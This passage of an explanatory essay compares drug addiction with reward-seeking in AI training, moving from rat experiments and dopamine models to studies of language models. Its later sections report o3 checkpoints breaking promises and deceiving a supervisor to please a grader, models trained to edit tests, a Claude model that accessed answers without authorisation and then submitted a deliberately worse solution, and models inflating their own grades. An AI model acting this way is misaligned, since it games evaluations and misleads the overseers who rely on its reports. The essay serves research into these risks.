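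In *Have we reproduced Rat Park?*, Khoo concludes that no direct replication of the experiments has succeeded, although other research supports the general idea that company and enriched surroundings protect rats. Khoo also cites research from the same period in which isolation often made rats less sensitive to drugs. If so, an isolated rat might take more morphine because it needs more for the same effect, not because it wants the effect more.

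*“A Walk on the Wild Side” of Addiction* (2019) reports that Alexander's team thought it more likely that morphine put rats living in a group at a social disadvantage and offered them little benefit. A drowsy rat is presumably worse at playing, mating and defending itself. On this account, living with other rats gave a rat reason to avoid morphine, whether or not company also relieved any loneliness that had made the drug attractive.

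### Company or drugs?

In *Volitional Social Interaction Prevents Drug Addiction in Rat Models*, Venniro and colleagues (2018) ran a stronger test by letting each rat choose between company and a drug. One lever briefly opened a door to another rat, and a second lever delivered methamphetamine or heroin. The rats overwhelmingly chose company. This held for males and females, at different doses, and for rats that had scored high on addiction tests like those described above.

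Company lost much of its advantage over drugs when it was delayed or came with a shock. The same kinds of change led rats to switch from sweet water to cocaine. To compete with a drug, a reward apparently has to come quickly and with few drawbacks, as well as being attractive. This agrees with the human experiments in which drinkers chose alcohol more often when they had to wait for the money offered instead.

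The same surroundings can also discourage use of one drug and encourage use of another. In experiments reviewed by Badiani, Caprioli and De Pirro (2019), rats that lived in the test chamber took more heroin and less cocaine than rats brought to an identical chamber only for drug sessions. People who use both drugs report a similar pattern, taking heroin mostly at home and cocaine mostly elsewhere. Results with cocaine may therefore not carry over to heroin, let alone to rewards that aren't drugs.

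### Are caged animals the abnormal case?

The neuroscientists Hyman and Malenka objected in 2001 that pressing for a drug hardly counts as compulsion when the alternative is "solitude in a shoebox cage". The objection applies to the laser experiments too, because Pascoli and colleagues housed their mice alone after surgery. An animal in such a cage may take any reward it can get, but it might behave differently in a burrow with a mate and young.

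Better housing often helps. *Animal models in psychedelic research* cites evidence that it weakens the rewarding effects of cocaine, fentanyl and alcohol. But in *The effect of adolescent social isolation on vulnerability for methamphetamine addiction behaviours*, female rats that had spent their adolescence alone worked no harder for methamphetamine than rats raised in groups. Their total intake did not differ significantly either, though the result was close to the threshold for significance, so a real difference is possible. In the experiments by Venniro and colleagues, rats chose company over drugs whether they lived alone or with others. The choices an animal has during the test seem to matter more than how it has been living.

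The cage is a poor guide to how often wild rats would become addicted, but it comes close to Byrnes's extreme case, a learner with almost nothing to compete with the reward. A lack of alternatives makes compulsion much more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. About a third of Pascoli's mice gave up direct stimulation of their dopamine cells to avoid a mild shock, even with almost nothing else to do. In Ahmed's experiments, up to 15% of the rats that had used the most cocaine chose it when they could have had sweet water instead.

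## Does a drug act on a person as reward acts on an AI in training?

A drug acts on a person only partly as reward acts on an AI in training. Both make the behaviour that came before them more likely. But a drug can also distort the signal that the brain learns from, whereas a training score is the signal that the algorithm is designed to use. Training also scores everything the system does, and it can give the system the kind of first exposure that a cautious person avoids by never trying a drug.

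### Prediction error and dopamine

How much a learner changes after a reward depends on how far the reward differs from what it expected. This gap is the prediction error. Schultz (2011), in *Potential Vulnerabilities of Neuronal Reward, Risk, and Decision Mechanisms to Addictive Drugs*, gives the simplest version:

error = reward received − reward predicted

new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × error

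Suppose a rat repeatedly hears a tone and then gets food worth 1. Its prediction starts at 0, and its learning rate is 0.5. The first three errors are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the prediction rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Once the prediction reaches 1, the error is 0 and learning stops, even though the food is still worth 1.

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found a similar pattern in dopamine cells. The cells fire in a burst when a reward is better than predicted, do not respond when it is as predicted, and fire less than usual when it is worse. After training, the burst comes at the tone and no longer at the food, because the animal now predicts the food but not the tone. Redish recounts that in 1996 Read Montague and colleagues recognised this signal as the error term in temporal-difference learning, an algorithm computer scientists had developed to train machines. The comparison between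 brains and trained AI systems therefore rests on a real mathematical similarity. Researchers still disagree about how much of learning dopamine causes, but animals do learn to repeat actions that stimulate their dopamine cells directly.

### Redish's model of addiction

Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), proposed that a drug adds a false error to the real one. In his model the error is

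*δ* = max{*γ*ᵈ(*R* + *V*′) − *V* + *D*, *D*}

Here *V* is the learned value of the situation before taking the drug, *V*′ is the value afterwards, and *R* is the drug's ordinary reward. The factor *γ*ᵈ reduces later rewards according to the delay *d*, and *D* is the extra dopamine that the drug releases chemically. *V* then rises by the learning rate times *δ*.

The table compares food with an equally rewarding drug. *R* is 1 for both and *D* is 0.025 for the drug, as in Redish's simulations. To keep the arithmetic simple, the learning rate is 0.5, there is no delay and *V*′ is 0.

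| Experience | Food: error | Food: value afterwards | Drug: error | Drug: value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.025 | 0.513 |
| 2nd | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.513 | 0.769 |
| 3rd | 0.250 | 0.875 | 0.256 | 0.897 |
| 7th | 0.016 | 0.992 | 0.025 | 1.021 |
| 100th | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 2.184 |

The two columns are almost the same initially. But the error for the drug cannot fall below 0.025, so its value keeps rising by 0.0125 with every dose. An alternative worth 1.5 would be more attractive than the drug at first but less attractive after 46 doses. Without the "max" in the equation, the drug's value would settle at 1.025, and the drug would be only slightly overvalued.

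In Redish's model, addiction is a mistake because the agent comes to turn down larger rewards for a smaller one. The agent in Turner's cocaine example, by contrast, travels to the drug because its reward is very large. Other rewards still affect the choices of Redish's agent, which fits the evidence on paying patients to abstain, but their influence shrinks with each dose. Redish therefore expected such payments to work best early in the move from casual use to addiction.

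Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in the brain grow without limit, because the brain adjusts to a drug. In another version of his simulation, each dose made dopamine 1% less effective. The values then stayed finite, but the agent behaved much as before.

A training score normally has nothing like *D*. When a language model finds a way to cheat its grader, the algorithm treats the high score as an ordinary reward, and its adjustments to the model shrink once the model gets that score every time. On Redish's account, cheating a grader is closer to drinking saccharin than to taking cocaine, because saccharin provides no energy but its sweetness sets off the normal signal in the normal way. The cheating could still become very common, but its value would not keep growing beyond the reward it earns.

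### Does learning from drugs really never stop?

Psychologists can test Redish's model with an effect called blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, and a light then starts to come on with the tone. The rat learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the food and leaves no error to learn from. If a drug always produces an error, a rat given the drug instead of food should learn about the light.

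Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler ran this test with cocaine in 2007, and the rats showed blocking as they would with food. Another experiment also went against the model. Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. If every dose adds value, the remaining lever should have become more attractive, but Redish acknowledges that the results did not fit this prediction.

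Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) tested nicotine in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*. Nicotine strengthens the bursts of dopamine cells, whereas cocaine tends to quieten the cells but keeps their dopamine around for longer. The 134 rats received either food or nicotine. Some learned about one cue for ten days before a second cue was added for four days, while others received no useful training with the first cue. All the rats could then press a lever that turned on the second cue. A rat with no interest in that cue would make about 50% of its presses on that lever.

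With food, earlier training reduced the share from 69% to 59%, which is blocking. With nicotine, the share was 55% without the earlier training and 57% with it, and neither figure was reliably above 50%. The nicotine rats had learned so little about the second cue that there was hardly anything to block, so the lack of a drop doesn't show that blocking was absent.

Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the quarter of rats that had responded most to the first nicotine cue. These rats made 91% of their presses for the first cue and 74% for the second, a drop that was not statistically significant. In a 2021 review, Redish says they behaved exactly as his model predicts. But with only seven rats, even a large drop could have failed to reach significance. The result is a reason to run a bigger experiment on vulnerable animals, but it does not outweigh the failed tests.

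Other versions of the theory can account for blocking. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a baseline that rises with long-term use, so the brain needs more reward to register an improvement. This model predicts blocking with cocaine. Schultz doubts that the steady rise in dopamine from a drug can mimic the brief burst of an error signal. He suggests instead that drugs enlarge positive errors and shrink negative ones. If a drug's effect were worth 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and positive errors counted double while negative errors counted half, the learned value would hover around 1.3, although the true average is 1.

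*Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) argues that models based on prediction error may fundamentally fail to match people's experience of addiction. Evidence about how surroundings affect addiction gives that criticism some support. An equation with a single *D* for heroin does not explain why most of the soldiers who became addicted in Vietnam stopped when they came home. To explain that, it would need to include the price of the drug and the other circumstances of their lives.

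### Habit

Prediction errors can also build habits. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for cheese, and researchers then make cheese disgusting by pairing it with nausea. A rat that plans ahead stops pressing because it no longer wants cheese, while a rat acting from habit continues because it has learned only that pressing is a good thing to do here. Rats usually stop after limited training but continue after long training. Cocaine, amphetamine and alcohol seem to make animals more likely to act from habit.

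The same may be true of people. Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes a study that compared 72 people dependent on cocaine with 53 others. The dependent group acted more from habit and adapted less when circumstances changed. They were already dependent when they were studied, so the difference could have existed before they took cocaine.

Habit alone can't explain addiction. Redish points out that someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs is not following a well-practised routine. He and his colleagues proposed in 2008 that addiction is a symptom with several possible causes, including overvaluing the drug, forming habits too quickly, holding false beliefs about what a drug will do, and caring too little about the future. Rats also seem to value a drug in more than one way. When each dose takes more lever presses than the last, they work harder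 for cocaine than for saccharin, yet most choose saccharin when offered both. Redish suggests that the first test draws on habit and the second on planning.

A model that deletes failing tests out of habit is like the rat that keeps pressing a lever for cheese it no longer wants. If the model instead works out what a new grader will accept, it is planning, and it could seek reward in unfamiliar situations.

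### Wanting and liking

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since 1993 that addiction increases how much people want a drug without increasing how much they like it. In their theory, dopamine makes a person want a reward, and other brain circuits produce the pleasure. Repeated doses can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything associated with it. This change, called sensitisation, may last for years.

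*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never ate on their own, but they still licked their lips when researchers put something sweet in their mouths. People with Parkinson's disease, who also lack dopamine, gave milkshakes normal ratings for pleasure. In another experiment, cocaine users could press a button for a very low dose of cocaine or a different button for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more often.

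In their 2024 restatement, Robinson and Berridge limit the theory to people who develop intense urges that persist even when they sincerely want to stop. They think many other users never become sensitised and can quit without much difficulty. They accept that people often take drugs to relieve withdrawal but doubt that withdrawal is the main problem, because people relapse months after it has ended and can become addicted to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal.

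Opioids are the hardest case for this account, but the best human evidence also comes from them. Critics point to brain scans of long-term heroin users in which 50 mg of heroin produced euphoria but no detectable release of dopamine. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that these people had taken methadone 24 hours earlier, and that tolerance can hide sensitisation so soon after a dose. Other scans, of former users who were not dependent, showed a change of 8–9% after morphine. Because such scans are insensitive, that change could reflect a nearly fivefold rise in dopamine. Robinson and Berridge concede that the human studies are few and conflict with one another. The soldiers' recovery is therefore good evidence about how people respond to heroin, but weaker evidence about what happens to a learner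 whose error signal has gone wrong.

The theory also gives a reason not to ask whether an AI system enjoys its score. If people can work for a drug they do not like, a system could pursue its score whether or not it had feelings about the score.

### How a score changes a language model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of these. If a response has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the model will produce it 1% of the time. Policy-gradient training changes the model after each scored response according to the rule

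change in weights = step size × (score − average score) × ∇ log π(response | prompt)

The weights are the model's adjustable numbers, and π(response | prompt) is the probability that the model gives that response to that prompt. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction to move the weights to make the response more probable. The earlier rule for choosing between rewriting a function and patching a line is a simple case of this one, so here too a score below average makes the response less probable.

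The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so a single score adjusts the probability of every token in the response. If a model reasons about what the grader wants and then makes an honest repair, a high score strengthens both the reasoning and the repair. Turner's argument that reward strengthens the preceding thinking accurately describes this step. Training needs many attempts before it can favour whichever of the two makes high scores more likely.

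"Score minus average score" plays much the same role as prediction error, but it reaches the learner differently. A drug acts inside the body, and the person can usually feel and remember it. In ordinary training, a program outside the model calculates the score and adjusts the model's weights after the response is finished. The model need not receive the number as text or remember the attempt. A soldier could decide to smoke heroin again because he remembered last night, whereas a model cheats again because training has made cheating more probable. A model is therefore less likely to learn to want the score by experiencing it, though it could still learn about scores from what it reads.

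### First exposure during training

A cautious person can go through life without ever trying heroin. It is much harder for a model in training to avoid ever cheating its grader, because it chooses its responses partly at random and makes a very large number of attempts. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to cheat on each attempt, the chance of at least one exposure is about 63% after 1,000 attempts and about 99.8% after 6,400 (1 − 0.999⁶⁴⁰⁰).

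The policy-gradient rule then makes the exploit more likely. In the simple model with two actions, suppose the step size is 1, the average score is 0.5 and the exploit scores 1. One success raises the chance of the exploit from 0.1% to about 0.27%, so the model would find it again after about 370 attempts on average, compared with about 1,000 for the first discovery. Developers use much smaller steps, so a single success has less effect in practice, but they also run many more attempts.

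Many people try heroin once and decide not to repeat it. A model in training cannot make that choice after trying an exploit, because the algorithm adjusts the model whether or not it would have approved of the change. To avoid the exploit altogether, the model would have to make trying it extremely unlikely beforehand. The chance per attempt would have to be less than about 1 in 640,000 to keep the risk of even one exposure in 6,400 attempts below 1%.

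This weakens the defence that Turner and Byrnes describe, in which an agent foresees what a reward would do to it and avoids that reward. But the calculation assumes that the exploit exists, that the grader fails to detect it and that every attempt has the same chance of finding it. If that chance were one in a billion, 6,400 attempts would almost certainly not find it. If the grader detected the cheating and gave it a low score, the same rule would make cheating rarer.

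### "Addicted" agents in simple games

Researchers have also built small agents that neglect their task for an easy reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used a policy-gradient algorithm to train agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Each agent had artificial needs to explore, pick things up and open doors, and these needs grew over time. The agent earned reward for relieving them and for reaching the goal. Some agents could also take an action that reset all three needs to zero.

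The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without that action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second, similar task, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without it and 0 of 20 with it. Adding a penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in every run of the first task.

The agents that failed did not earn more reward, even by their own measure. An agent loses reward as its needs grow and gains reward when it relieves them, so over a whole episode relief can earn it at most 0.75, the amount it could collect by resetting its needs at the start. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by resetting once or twice and finishing the task. The trained agents never learned to do this, and their choices stayed close to random. They look more like agents that failed to learn than like addicts who had lost interest in everything else.

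Metoyer also cites earlier simulations by Behzadan and colleagues, who worked out when simple agents playing the game Snake develop "addictive" policies towards a drug-like reward. Such agents are illustrations and can't be used to estimate how often people become addicted, because the programmer decides how rewarding the "drug" is and what else is available. Metoyer makes no claim about evolved or learned rewards. The grid agents show that a training run may not produce the policy that would earn the most reward, so the proof described earlier, that wireheading beats honest work, is not enough to predict what a trained system will do.

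### Every attempt gets a score

A drug is usually one of many experiences in a person's life, and others, such as work, meals and time with children, have their own rewards. Reinforcement learning scores every attempt, and usually no other reward competes with that score. Training therefore influences an AI system's behaviour more strongly than a drug influences most people's, which supports Christiano's view that even a small advantage for tracking the grader could add up.

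The score in AI training usually rewards the intended task, whereas heroin does not reward a man for looking after his children. If 99 out of 100 high scores go to honest repairs, training mostly strengthens honest repairs. The score is always present in training, but that makes reward-seeking more likely only if thinking about the grader leads to higher scores than simply doing the work.

### People keep learning

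People keep learning all their lives, so any dose could change what they want, whereas developers often fix a model's weights before releasing it. If such a model finds an exploit while working for a customer, the high score does not make it more likely to cheat the next customer. The model may still repeat the exploit within the same conversation, or later if it keeps notes. Fixed weights reduce the risk that a model becomes "addicted" after release, but the risk remains for systems that keep training on their work.

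Fixed weights also rule out the usual way people recover. Most people who become dependent on cocaine stop within a few years, as their jobs, families and circumstances change. A model that has learned to seek reward will not stop over time if its weights are fixed. Its developers would have to retrain it or go back to an earlier copy, an option nobody has when treating a person.

### Bodies, withdrawal and evolved drives

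A language model has no body, so it does not fall ill from withdrawal when a reward stops. This makes persistent reward-seeking somewhat less likely, though perhaps not by much if Robinson and Berridge are right that withdrawal is not the main cause of addiction. Drugs also act chemically on the brain that learns from them, which a score does not do to a model, and this difference probably matters more. If Redish, Schultz, or Robinson and Berridge are even partly right, drugs are unusually dangerous because they distort learning or sensitise the brain, so rates of drug dependence would overstate the risk from an ordinary reward.

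Gambling is a reason not to rely too heavily on that difference. Psychiatrists now treat problem gambling much like an addiction, although a slot machine puts no chemical into the player. Problem gamblers have often had a big win, and many explain away their losses. An ordinary reward can apparently take over a person's life if it comes in the right pattern.

A language model also lacks the inborn drives that can protect people by competing with a drug, as Christiano's doubt about the human evidence implies. It may have learned other aims from human writing or earlier training. Whether those aims are strong enough to compete with a score depends on the particular model, so evidence from people cannot answer that question.

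### Language models know about graders

A model's early knowledge of reward, which led Turner to revise his view in 2025, can also make the model less dependent on luck to find an exploit. If this knowledge raises the chance of trying an exploit from one in 1,000 to one in 10 per attempt, the model will need about 10 attempts on average to find it instead of 1,000.

A model's knowledge can also protect against reward-seeking, since the model has read that cheating is wrong as well as how to do it. But unlike a person who has been warned about heroin, a model in training cannot avoid its grader. On balance, the difference makes reward-seeking more likely in language models than the human evidence alone would suggest.

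### Many people, one policy

About a quarter of Americans who have tried heroin have been dependent on it at some time. That figure describes people with different genes, histories and surroundings, so it can't simply be read as the chance that a particular AI system will seek reward.

Suppose a quarter of all training runs produced a reward-seeking model. A company that trained one model and ran a million copies of it would have a 75% chance of no reward-seekers and a 25% chance of a million. The expected number is 250,000, the same as if each copy had been trained separately, but the worst case is much worse. When one person in a family becomes addicted, the others can step in, but copies of a faulty model all share the fault and would make poor monitors of one another.

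Copies of a model do not always act alike, because they receive different prompts and choose their words partly at random. A single model might therefore seek reward in only a quarter of its tasks. The rate of addiction in people does not measure how often a model does this either.

The nearest equivalent to the human rate would be the share of separately trained models that seek reward. That share could be far from both 0% and 100% even if developers trained every model in the same way, since Pascoli's mice split into two groups despite similar genes and identical training. To estimate it, researchers would have to repeat the same training many times with different random choices. Metoyer did this 80 times with a tiny agent on a grid, but doing it with a leading language model would be very expensive.

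## Do language models trained by reward come to pursue the grader's approval?

Some language models do come to pursue the grader's approval, at least in part. Late in a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, the model broke a promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This is the most direct evidence so far. It comes from Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, who published the results in July 2026. The definition of reward-seeking used earlier comes from the same research.

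### Why good behaviour doesn't settle the question

In the earlier programming example, repairing the program satisfies both the user and the grader, so a good score doesn't show whether the model serves the user or the grader. When a model has learned the wrong lesson, developers usually add training examples in which the right and wrong lessons lead to different actions. In the coin game, they could move the coin around the level. This works less well against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will also score well on the new examples.

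A model's written reasoning reveals only some of its reward-seeking. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints of o3 (copies that OpenAI saved during training) reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The model must therefore have acted for the grader in some transcripts without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

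Højmark and colleagues therefore changed a model's beliefs about its grader and measured whether the model's behaviour changed too. They changed the beliefs through synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on invented articles, memos and textbooks that all treat a false claim as true.

The false claims concerned coding style, where neither option is better. In the programming language Python, for example, a programmer can build a list in a single expression, called a comprehension, or step by step in a loop. One copy of the model read thousands of documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy read documents in which the grader rewards loops and users prefer comprehensions. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

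grader gap = share of answers with comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops.

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points towards the grader's preference. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one unaffected by the documents would have a gap near zero.

The documents need to describe users as preferring the opposite of what the grader prefers, because models tend to assume that everybody agrees. In early trials with only one preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law and started writing comprehensions. A model that starts writing comprehensions after reading that the grader likes them might be trying to please users, unless it also believes that users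 want loops.

The researchers repeated the procedure with single and double quotation marks and with two ways of handling errors. They also tested the grader's preferences against those of OpenAI's leadership and against an invented EU law, which they expected to matter least. The documents described only what each authority wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the models had no example to copy.

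To average the results, the researchers compared odds instead of percentages, because a style that already appears in 95% of answers cannot become much more common. On this scale a rise from 90% to 99% counts slightly more than a rise from 50% to 90%, because the first multiplies the odds by 11 (from 9 to 99) and the second multiplies them by 9 (from 1 to 9).

### Checking the method on models with known aims

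Nobody knows in advance which authority an ordinary model favours, so the researchers first tested their method on three models they had trained to favour a known one. They started from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, and trained one version to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

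The method did less well on three other sets of tasks, in which the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and that the training to please users had worked least well. Their explanation is plausible, since that version did move towards users compared with the original. But the result suggests that the method is better at comparing related models than at establishing which authority a single model favours.

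### How o3 changed during training

The o3 checkpoints came from a run in which OpenAI trained the model to be more capable and left out safety training. The researchers took four of them, from early to late in the run, and made 36 copies of each to cover every combination of style and authorities. They then gave the copies 14 sets of programming tasks.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps among those other authorities, such as between users and leadership, changed much less, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to anything it read about what people wanted.

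The grader's advantage over users clearly grew on short Python tasks, but the estimated probability that it had grown on tasks combining coding with an ethical dilemma was only 17%.

### Honesty that depended on the grader

Quotation marks matter little, so the researchers also tested whether beliefs about the grader affected honesty. In one task, the model needs a file-editing tool but must get permission from a supervisor, who demands a promise never to use that tool. The model can keep the promise and admit it could not finish, or break the promise and finish. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

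| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint sided with the grader in both conditions. In one hand-picked transcript, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests anyway, and decided to deceive the supervisor. A second task, in which the model had to falsify a report to regulators to avoid bad consequences, produced a similar pattern.

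The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before reading the documents as after, so they did not make it more dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. The simplest explanation is that it had already assumed graders reward finished tasks, as they usually do in ordinary programming exercises.

A model that pursues the grader's approval could pass an honesty test because it believes someone is grading its honesty. Training it further on honesty might not help much if all it learned was when graders reward honest answers.

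### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research had separately trained two models to reward-hack by rewarding any solution that passed its tests, even if the model had edited the tests. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to both models, using the same documents as before. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points before Redwood's training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose from 2 points to 15.

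The documents never mentioned editing tests. A model that had learned only to edit tests would have had no reason to change its coding style to suit the grader, so training on one kind of cheating seems to have produced a more general tendency to adapt to graders' preferences. Redwood had also noticed that gpt-oss-120b picked up cheating faster than Kimi and reasoned about reward more openly, which is consistent with its larger increase.

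### Models that companies have released

The two models were also measured as released, before they learned to cheat, and their gaps differed greatly. The gap for gpt-oss-120b was 33 points, which is substantial for a model that nobody had deliberately taught to hack. The 2-point gap for Kimi K2.5 suggests almost no reward-seeking, but the documents were about OpenAI's graders and leadership, and a model from another company may not treat them as its own. In some tasks Kimi hardly ever mentioned the documents' contents. Højmark and colleagues say they had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results, so a gap near zero on a new model may only mean that the training did not instill the beliefs.

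They tested GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had gone through safety training, with a method that required fewer resources. They stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt and asked the model to consider them. With the preferences in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over users by 17 points and over the leadership by 5. The shift was clearer with the preferences in the developer's instructions.

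Those figures are hard to interpret because a capable model can recognise such a prompt as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the style users preferred. A model might do this out of loyalty to users or because it expects the real grader to reward that loyalty.

### Could something else explain the trend in o3?

With the preferences in the system or developer instructions, o3's early checkpoint favoured the grader more than its late one did, so the prompt method did not show reward-seeking growing during training. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the prompt method cannot rank checkpoints, partly because they expected reward-seeking to rise and the document-based method showed that it did. Preferring the method that gives the expected answer is risky, but they also have independent reasons. The late checkpoint was generally less reliable at following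 instructions in prompts, and it spent more of its reasoning on whether it was being tested.

Later checkpoints might also have been better at remembering the documents. On ten of the task sets, about 1% of the early checkpoint's answers with the longest reasoning mentioned something from the documents, compared with 11% of the late checkpoint's. The average gap still grew when the researchers counted only answers that recalled the preferences correctly. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of those ten sets, so better recall could still explain part of the trend.

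Some documents may also have been easier to believe than others. A model trained extensively on programming exercises may find it plausible that a grader checks quotation marks but absurd that OpenAI's executives care about them. When asked to rate the documents' realism, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower scores for every authority, which is weak evidence against this explanation. A stronger test would set the grader against another authority that would plausibly have rules about code, such as Python's official style guide. The researchers suggest this test but have not run it.

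None of these explanations easily accounts for the size of the change on the promise task. But the trend comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. OpenAI's safety training might have reduced the tendency or only taught the model when to hide it, and checkpoints without that training cannot show which.

### What this means for Turner's claim

Turner originally claimed that training by reward does not guarantee a system that pursues reward. The o3 results are compatible with that, since even the late checkpoint took actions aimed at the grader in fewer than half of the transcripts from tests designed to provoke such actions. But the results refute a stronger claim that people sometimes read into his essay, that reward only builds habits and never an interest in the reward itself.

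They also fit his account of how reward works, because the o3 checkpoints were already producing reasoning about graders that a high score could strengthen. The gap grew during training, as Christiano predicted.

Turner's remaining prediction, that ordinary training will not produce systems that reliably choose reward over the task, is still largely untested. The code works whichever quotation marks the model uses, so pleasing the grader on style barely affects the user. On the promise task, the late checkpoint gave up honesty to finish its task. The model that returned an even number when the user wanted an odd one did choose reward over the task, but that was a single transcript the researchers selected.

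The measurements also cannot distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. Both would have a large gap, but the second would have no reason to please graders who could no longer change it.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They found that models that learned to cheat the grader on coding exercises also behaved worse in situations unlike those exercises. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the models to misbehave there.

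Højmark and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for cheating teaches it to treat the grader's approval and the real task as separate goals. Results from inoculation prompting support this idea. In this method, developers tell the model during training that it should cheat, so that cheating no longer goes against their instructions. This reduces the wider misbehaviour but does not always prevent it. Cheating still earns the same score, so the harm must depend partly on how the model interprets the cheating.

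Wider misbehaviour differs from reward-seeking, however, because a model that has learned to ignore its developers' wishes may misbehave even where no grader could reward it.

### Hidden awareness of graders in Claude

Researchers can also look for thoughts about graders in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor detected signs of such thoughts in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, even when the model's written reasoning did not mention a grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes its tendency to reason about grading as worth watching but having "only modest behavioral effects".

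Anthropic (2026) reported that in its next models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, hidden awareness of graders was most common in coding exercises whose graders were easy to exploit. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026), it appeared in about 24% of training episodes in those exercises, and in 6% the model was actively trying to exploit the grader. In the rest of the 24%, the model apparently just expected someone to grade its work.

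Anthropic then tested whether these thoughts affected the model's actions. Its researchers identified the activity pattern associated with grader awareness and suppressed it while the model worked. The model received less reward and showed fewer of the habits that graders encouraged, so the thoughts had some influence. But most of these habits concerned style and presentation, and suppressing the pattern did not make the model noticeably more misaligned. If grader awareness had been the main reason the model behaved well, suppressing it should have made the model's behaviour much worse. The pattern was also weaker in ordinary use than in the training exercises where it was common.

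These findings are more reassuring than those from o3, but the studies tested different things. Anthropic made a model think less about graders in general, while Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed a grader would reward. A model that behaves the same when it thinks less about graders could still change its behaviour if it learned that they reward something else.

Højmark and colleagues describe an incident in which an earlier Claude model, Mythos, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. The model was thinking carefully about how its work would look to a checker, although its immediate aim was to avoid getting caught. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research examined why OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on another company during a test.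 Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' most common reason was to learn how the scoring worked.

### Models that grade themselves

Wireheading is easiest when a model sets its own score. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, which contains the proof described earlier, also tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They learned to do single-digit arithmetic, classify film reviews and summarise news articles in one sentence. The experiment compared three kinds of training:

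- an outside measure of quality set the reward, and the model gave itself no grade
- the model graded its own answer, but the outside measure still set the reward
- the model graded its own answer, and that grade was the reward

For summaries, the outside quality score measured how closely the wording matched a reference summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. When this score alone set the reward, it was about 0.20. When Llama's own grades set the reward, the model largely stopped learning the task. Its grades rose to about 0.95, but its quality score stayed near 0.05.

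Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. On summaries, self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so control over the reward accounts for at most about 0.37 of the 0.92. The inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20, even when the grades set the reward. Mistral inflated its grades for arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right, so taking an easy reward does not always stop a model from learning its task.

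The models wireheaded in the sense that they controlled the measurement, but this does not show that they wanted reward. Giving a high grade was easy for the models to try, and each high grade made the next one more likely. The training rule would have produced the same result in a model with no idea what a reward was. To test whether these models sought reward, researchers would have to change what the models believed earned it and see whether the grades they gave changed.

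### Do rules against gaming a grader protect a model?

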